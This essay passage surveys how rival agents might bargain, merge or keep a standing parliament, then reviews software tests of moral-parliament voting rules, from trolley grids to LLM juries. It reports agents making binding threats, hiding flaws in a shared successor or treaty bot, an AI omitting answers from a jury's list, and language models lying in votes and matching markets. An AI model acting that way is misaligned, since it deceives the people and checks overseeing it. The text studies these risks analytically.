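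If a deal depends on what each side would get without one, an agent can gain by making the other's alternative worse. Suppose agent 2 has a 40% chance of winning a war, which would give it full control and bring about C, and binds itself to destroy everything if it loses. Ignoring other damage, war now means a 40% chance of C and a 60% chance of ruin. Agent 1 ranks C above ruin, so it should accept C for certain instead of fighting. Both agents can work out from their rankings that the threat gives agent 2 full control.

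Agent 1 can make the same threat. War would then bring certain ruin, so both agents would prefer any of A, B or C to war, and their relative strength would no longer help them choose among the three.

Agent 2 would rather live with A than cause ruin, so its threat works only if it has really bound itself to carry it out. Forethought thinks superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, which would help agents trade without trusting each other. But its *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that groups could also use binding commitments, or modify themselves, to make threats. If agent 1 had already bound itself never to give in, a binding threat from agent 2 would lead to a 60% chance of ruin.

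Even rare failures could be very harmful. Forethought considers a future in which 1% of all resources go into carrying out threats. This reduces the value of the future by at most two percentage points if bad outcomes count as much as good ones, but it makes the future worse than nothing if they count a hundred times as much.

A parliament could forbid threats, but its members would have to agree on what counts as a threat. Forethought points out that existing laws against extortion still allow some threats that destroy value, which suggests that threats are hard to define. It also doubts that all sides would accept and keep a stricter law. A ban would favour agents that are less able to destroy things, so the others would want something in return.

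### Merging into one successor

Agents can remove the option of leaving by merging into one successor that holds all their assets. Agents with cardinal utilities can have the successor maximise a weighted sum of those utilities, but agents with only ordinal preferences must give it either a single agreed ranking or their separate rankings and a voting rule.

A successor with a single ranking is clearly one agent, but its makers have to settle every conflict in advance, and the ranking won't cover options that nobody thought to include. A successor with a built-in parliament can handle new options if it can work out how each original agent would have ranked them. It is one agent in the sense that it controls all the resources, but its choices can still cycle or depend on the agenda.

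The built-in parliament restores many of the conditions that philosophers assume for moral theories. The delegates have no armies, can't copy themselves to get more seats and can't break their promises unless their designers let them. The agents therefore have to solve most problems of rivalry before the merger, when each can still misreport its values or hide a flaw in the successor.

The handover is risky because if agent 1 transfers everything first, agent 2 can attack it while it is undefended. The agents could instead take turns transferring a tenth of their forces. If each agent's chance of winning is proportional to its forces, agent 1's chance falls from 60% to about 57% after its first transfer and returns to 60% after agent 2's. But both agents have to trust the successor with the forces it has already received.

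### Agents that disagree about the facts

A merger with fixed weights can miss good deals when the agents expect different things to happen. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

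Suppose Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 each from sharing it. A robot that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights can't make this bet. It always shares the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and other weights also leave at least one of them worse off than the bet.

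Critch proved that to avoid wasting such opportunities, the machine must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned beforehand to what the machine observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and she gets the whole cake. If the parties share beliefs, the weights stay fixed. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) develops the same result.

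Critch's theorem requires utilities, but ordinal agents can make some of these bets too. An ordinal Alice can't tell whether a 90% chance of the whole cake is better than half for certain, but she can tell that it is better than a 50% chance of the whole cake. Agents 1 and 2 could replace their 60–40 lottery with a bet on an event that agent 1 thinks is 80% likely and agent 2 thinks is 50% likely, choosing A if it happens and C if it doesn't. Agent 1 then thinks its favourite has an 80% chance instead of 60%, and agent 2 thinks its own favourite has a 50% chance instead of 40%.

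How much this matters depends on how often advanced agents disagree about facts. Tomasik expects very rational agents to have few lasting factual disagreements, and Forethought thinks that superintelligent advice could make investors' expectations more similar. But Critch expects differing beliefs to play a key role in negotiations. Disagreement can also prevent peace. If two agents each think they have a 60% chance of winning a war over a resource, no division of it will satisfy both unless they expect the war to destroy at least a sixth of it.

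Critch's result doesn't determine the starting weights. A machine that serves only Alice is also Pareto optimal, but Bob would never agree to build it. Critch lists as open problems the parties' fallback options and their incentive to exaggerate how well they could do alone. The bet must also be binding, because once the cake looks red, Bob would prefer a different machine.

### Keeping a standing parliament

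Agents that don't trust a merger can stay separate and keep voting. They can settle issues as they arise, but they need rules for raising new issues, admitting new agents and counting copies of an agent. They also need a reason to obey each decision. If they keep their own armies, their agreement is a treaty, which lasts only while each agent prefers it to leaving.

Changes in the agents' strength make such a treaty less stable. Suppose the parliament decides by lottery, with seats split 60–40 in agent 1's favor, and war still has a 10% chance of ending in ruin. If agent 2's chance of winning a war that doesn't end in ruin rises above about 44%, war gives it a better chance of C than the lottery's 40%, and it can no longer be sure that it should stay. Adjusting the seats to match its strength would keep it in the parliament, but would also reward every agent for continuing to arm.

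Joint control of resources makes leaving less attractive. If the parliament controls most of the hardware and weapons, a member that leaves has little to fight with. The more resources the members hand over, the closer their treaty comes to a merger. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several stakeholders jointly supervise any autonomous military force, with active measures to prevent an AI-enabled coup.

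Some voting procedures also need an outside enforcer. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) defines a compromise for two agents that have only rankings. A policy's score for an agent is the share of all policies that the agent likes no better than that one, and the compromise is a policy that maximizes the lower of the two agents' scores. To reach it, the first agent offers a set of policies. The second either picks one of them or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first must choose.

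Suppose the policies are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the first agent wants a low number while the second wants a high one. If the first offers only the numbers from 0 to 0.1, the second can reply with the equally large set from 0.9 to 1, and the first's best choice is then 0.9. The first does best by offering everything from 0 to 0.5, from which the second picks 0.5. The arbitrator doesn't need to know either agent's ranking, so neither agent has to report one truthfully. But the method treats the agents as equals, and someone must stop the second from replying with a set smaller than the first's offer.

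Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals could enforce an agreement with "treaty bots", AI systems built for that purpose. The two sides could build one together and make it transparent to both. This fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't detect. The less skilled side could instead design the bot and let the more skilled side inspect it, but this works only if the less skilled side can build a good enough bot. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to be more useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them.

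Punishment may also work differently on AI agents. Threatening to delete a copy won't deter it if it cares only about a shared goal. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties may have to target the group's goals or whoever created it. A parliament could do this by taking seats or resources from every copy that shares the offender's values.

Distance makes enforcement harder still. Tomasik imagines agents spread across galaxies, where a round of negotiations takes 110 million years and a distant faction could destroy any inspectors. It might be safer for every region to contain all the factions in the right proportions, so that each can keep the others in check. Before they spread out, the agents could also agree on a compromise and send the same mixture everywhere. But Tomasik doubts that complex agents could preserve their goals for billions of years, so even groups that began with identical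 values might eventually come into conflict.

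## Moral parliaments and voting rules tested in software

Researchers have built several of these procedures into software, mostly for single machines that must act under moral uncertainty. An early example, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020), used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, but replaced the single reward with scores from competing moral theories.

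### Trolley problems on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman compared variance voting, which gives the theories' scores an equal spread, with a rule they called Nash voting. Their program moved around a small grid on which a runaway trolley would hit X people unless the program intervened. Each moral theory supplied a number for every outcome, and the designers fixed the credence in each theory in advance.

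Nash voting takes its name from the Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone, and is unrelated to Nash's bargaining solution. Each theory has the same budget of votes, which it can cast for or against any action at any step. The program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total. Each theory is a learning program trained to get the best results by its own standards.

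One test offered a compromise. Deontology here means a theory that counts only the harm the program itself causes.

| | Push a large man onto the track | Divert the trolley, hitting two people | Do nothing, so that it hits X people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Under Nash voting, the agent never diverted the trolley, apart from a few training errors. The theory with more credence won by putting its whole voting budget behind its preferred option, so 51% of the credence gave it full control, as under majority voting. Compromises occasionally appeared when Ecoffet and Lehman trained each theory against opponents it couldn't identify, which made tactical voting harder.

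Variance voting easily chose the compromise, which was to divert the trolley. In a single decision with five people on the track, it picks this option whenever utilitarianism has between 25% and 75% of the credence. Tactical voting was impossible because the program read each theory's scores directly.

Another test had only two options: divert the trolley towards one person or let it hit X people. A larger X should help utilitarianism, but it made no difference under Nash voting because both theories used all their votes. In a version with two trolleys in a row, where the number of people threatened by the second was unknown in advance, the theories saved some votes if the first threatened only a few people.

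Variance voting responded to X even with one trolley. Rescaling each decision separately would have prevented this, as it did in Jenny's case. Ecoffet and Lehman instead averaged each theory's variance over all the situations the program could encounter, which sets the same exchange rate between theories in every situation. Averaging this way would also answer Gustafsson's objection in the case of the person about to read a new paper. The two theories have the same average variance there, so the person would always choose the safe option.

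But the exchange rate then depends on which other options are available. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Neither theory would ever recommend it, yet in many cases adding it made the program do nothing instead of diverting the trolley. For a single decision with five people on the track, the program diverts the trolley only if utilitarianism has more than 50% of the credence. The doomsday option raises that threshold to about 89%. Deleting the option would fix this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to extend that remedy to more complex ones. Nash voting didn't have this problem.

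However, Nash voting was often unstable in training. Ecoffet and Lehman also worried that a theory might learn to create emergencies for the others to make them use up their votes, though they didn't test this. Rival agents would have the same incentive.

### Language models as judges

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote their theories' scores by hand, but Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, had a language model supply them. They prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge each action from five standpoints: consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. The model gave a degree of belief in each action, and the combined beliefs became an extra reward for a program that had already learned its task. Dubey and colleagues report better consistency and adaptability than with other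 ways of combining the beliefs.

The method comes from engineering, where several sensors may monitor the same machine. It measures how much each source conflicts with the others and gives less weight to those that conflict most. This makes sense for sensors, because one that disagrees with the rest may be broken, but applied to moral theories it penalises dissent. If four theories favour an action and a fifth opposes it, the fifth is outnumbered and also loses part of its weight. In a moral parliament, it would keep its seats however much it disagreed.

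Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, objects that the moral scores influence how the program pursues its goal, but not whether it should pursue it. In Yaacov's example, someone wants to launch a weather balloon, but every available site would require destroying a village's only source of clean water. A parliament that can choose only between launch sites can't cancel the launch. Yaacov proposes a system that reasons through moral arguments in ordinary language, but hasn't tested one.

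### Weights that change with the option

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, also change a theory's weight, but they do so when its judgments are unreliable. In an example they work through on paper, a small firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either a hospital's insulin in one room or an unconscious patient in another. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last, which the robot's computer predicts badly.

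Suppose the robot has 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which requires calculating the consequences of every act, and 40% in two-level utilitarianism, which requires following rules where they exist and calculating only where they don't. The two-level theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient but not the insulin. Szabo and Modgil give that rule-based judgment a reliability of 1 and the three calculated judgments 0.1.

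For each room, the robot multiplies each theory's credence by the reliability of that theory's judgment, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The credences for the left room stay at 60% and 40%. For the right room, the products are 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to about 13% and 87%.

| | Left room: score | Left room: weight | Right room: score | Right room: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 60% | 0 | 13% |
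| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 40% | 3 | 87% |
| Weighted average | **2.2** | | **2.61** | |

The robot goes to the room on the right, although both theories rank the room on the left higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, Arrow's condition that if every individual ranking places one option above another, the combined ranking must too. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can violate this principle when the weights vary by option.

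They describe the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose a university's easy department admits 80% of women and 75% of men, and its hard department admits 30% of women and 25% of men. If 20 women apply to the easy department and 80 to the hard one, 40 of the 100 women get in. If 80 men apply to the easy department and 20 to the hard one, 65 of the 100 men get in. Women do better in each department but worse overall, because more of them applied to the hard one. In the robot's case, the left room's average depends mostly on the theory that gives low scores, and the right room's average depends mostly on the theory that gives high scores.

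Szabo and Modgil argue that this isn't a problem, but their analogy suggests otherwise. At the university, the departmental rates are the fairer comparison and the overall rates are misleading. The robot's scores within each theory correspond to the departmental rates, and both favour the left room. If the robot's predictions are poor, there is reason to lower the estimate of the insulin's value within each theory, and the two theories might then no longer favour the same room.

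Weights that vary by option also require more information than an ordinary weighted sum. Adding 10 to both of act utilitarianism's scores leaves its preferences the same, but the averages become 8.2 for the left room and about 3.9 for the right, so the robot's choice changes. Adding a constant to one theory's scores never changes the winner of an ordinary weighted sum. Szabo and Modgil's theories would therefore need a common zero point as well as a common unit.

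### One parliament, six ways to divide the money

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that helps donors deal with uncertainty, has a website called the *Moral Parliament Tool*. Users fill a parliament with delegates and divide money among charities. Each delegate represents a worldview, which consists of an attitude to risk and numbers between 0 and 1 for the importance of various considerations. These include which creatures matter, whether future people count, and whether preventing harm is more important than creating benefits.

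The tool has 19 hypothetical projects. Each has a scale, which is the value it would have, if it succeeded, for someone who cared about everything it did. The tool scores each project under each worldview by combining the project's scale, its chances of failing or backfiring, and the worldview's priorities.

Rethink Priorities used the tool to model the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible. In a 2019 survey, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism. The model parliament therefore gives two thirds of its seats to utilitarians, a quarter of whom care only about reducing suffering. The delegates considered nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

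| Rule | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Mostly to preventing catastrophes |
| Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness (the weighted sum) | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Projects in all three areas, with little for standard global health work |
| Moral Marketplace, where each worldview spends its own share | The widest spread of projects |
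| Nash bargaining | Nearly the same as the Moral Marketplace |

The delegates, their values and the projects are the same in every row, so the rule alone could determine whether a donor gives everything to shrimp or supports all three areas. Part of this difference arises because delegates in the ranked-choice vote choose between projects and can't propose a split. Rethink Priorities assumed that additional money for a project does less and less good, which encourages splitting, but found the same general pattern without this assumption.

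The results also depend on the scores given to projects. The Cassandra Fund, which campaigns for laws against existential threats, has a default scale more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project. Yet in a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, it does poorly under the weighted sum, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities multiplied the fund's scale by ten, the weighted sum and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still didn't. Nash bargaining's result changed despite its scale invariance because raising only one project's score changed the worldviews' preferences.

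Rethink Priorities chose default scales that ranked the projects in an intuitive order under each worldview. But those rankings don't determine the scores that a weighted sum needs, and the tool assigns scores even under a Kantian worldview, which may provide only a ranking. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that scoring may not suit some worldviews, because deontologists might care about whether an action is permissible instead of how much value it has.

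The voting rule also determines how much influence extreme delegates have. Suppose some delegates think no amount of extra income could be worth a life. Rethink Priorities notes that these delegates would have very little influence if the parliament used the median delegate's values, but could have much more under a weighted sum or approval voting.

### Borda voting over a crowd's values

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, took their delegates' weights from people's choices in the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. They used the answers of 51,122 people who had completed all 13 dilemmas, and scored how often each person's choices fitted each of six principles, three utilitarian and three deontological. They then filled parliaments of 100 delegates in proportion to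 those scores, using one person's scores for some parliaments and everyone's average for others.

The parliaments then decided the dilemmas by majority vote, My Favourite Theory or the Borda rule. Kuilman and colleagues counted how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. The Borda rule seemed to do well on average, but they declined to call it significantly better, because the count depends on how they translated each principle into a rule about cars and pedestrians. They left out virtue ethics because it is hard to translate.

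The experiment also couldn't test what distinguishes the Borda rule. Every dilemma had only two options, and each delegate could give an option 1, 0 or −1 points, so the rule amounted to a majority vote in which indifferent delegates abstained. Compromise options, cycles and the effects of clones all require at least three options.

Another flaw in the weights is that they can give one moral outlook two parties' worth of seats. For example, someone who always saves the larger number of people scores highly on both the principle of saving the most human lives and that of saving the most lives of any kind.

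### Juries from three centuries

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, tested ballots with more options. Freedman aims to keep AI systems in line with changing values by having a jury choose among a language model's possible answers. Each juror is a small model of one person's preferences. It scores every answer, but the vote uses only the resulting ranking.

Freedman simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Their scores depended on how much they valued six moral concerns, such as care, authority and purity, and Freedman chose the typical weights for each century by hand. Each jury had 30 members and was drawn at random 200 times. The next table lists, by number, the answer that won most often.

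| Question | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | 21st-century jury | Mixed jury: plurality and instant runoff | Mixed jury: Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | **6** | **8** |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 (1 under Borda) | **4** | **6** |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 (4 under Borda and Copeland) | 3 | 3 |

Instant runoff is the single transferable vote with one winner, and Copeland's method elects the option that wins the most pairwise contests. The four rules agreed in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three cases when the juries were mixed.

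The two disagreements follow the same pattern. The 16th-century jurors mostly agree, so their favourite starts with a block of first places and wins under the two rules that rely on them. The Borda rule and Copeland's method also count lower places, and both choose the favourite of the 20th-century jury, whose values lie between those of the other two juries. These two rules therefore found a compromise from rankings alone, without bargaining. A test with three questions and invented jurors can't show how often this would happen.

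Freedman chose instant runoff mainly because it resists clones, and language models tend to produce groups of similar answers. The Borda rule may already be more common in AI. Freedman cites a 2023 proof that the standard method of training language models on human feedback implicitly applies this rule when pooling many people's judgments.

Freedman also argues that the jury limits the AI's control, because the AI can only propose answers and the jury chooses among them. But an AI that writes the list can leave out an answer it doesn't want, and instant runoff doesn't prevent this, although it does protect against clones (near-identical answers).

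### Delegates that argue and lie

In all these systems, one designer supplied or inferred the delegates' values, set their weights and carried out the result, and no delegate could leave. Only the delegates under Nash voting learned to vote tactically. The tests are therefore better evidence about how the rules combine the delegates' values than about how rivals would negotiate.

Language models can argue and fill in their own ballots. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), copies of the same model discussed moral dilemmas in groups over six rounds. The groups were more willing than a single model to approve of breaking moral norms for the greater good. Since each group contained only copies of one model, the shift can't have come from combining different starting views. Debate might likewise move language-model delegates away from the theories they represent before they vote.

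Other experiments give the models a reason to lie. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model receives a set of preferences, a voting rule and information about the election, and then submits a ballot. A separate program tries every ballot the model could have cast. This shows whether a model that voted honestly could have gained by lying, and whether a model that lied found the best lie.

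In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language models ranked possible partners and a fixed procedure matched them. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills as many places as it can from first choices before considering second choices, an agent can do better by ranking a safer option first. Models that had information about the others' preferences and submitted false rankings got partners who were higher in their true preferences.

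Under a more complicated procedure, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, few of the lies succeeded, and many left the liar with a worse partner, even where a profitable lie should have been possible. The experiment couldn't establish whether the models had misunderstood the procedure or overthought their strategy. The complexity didn't stop them from lying, and more capable agents might find the profitable lies that these models missed.
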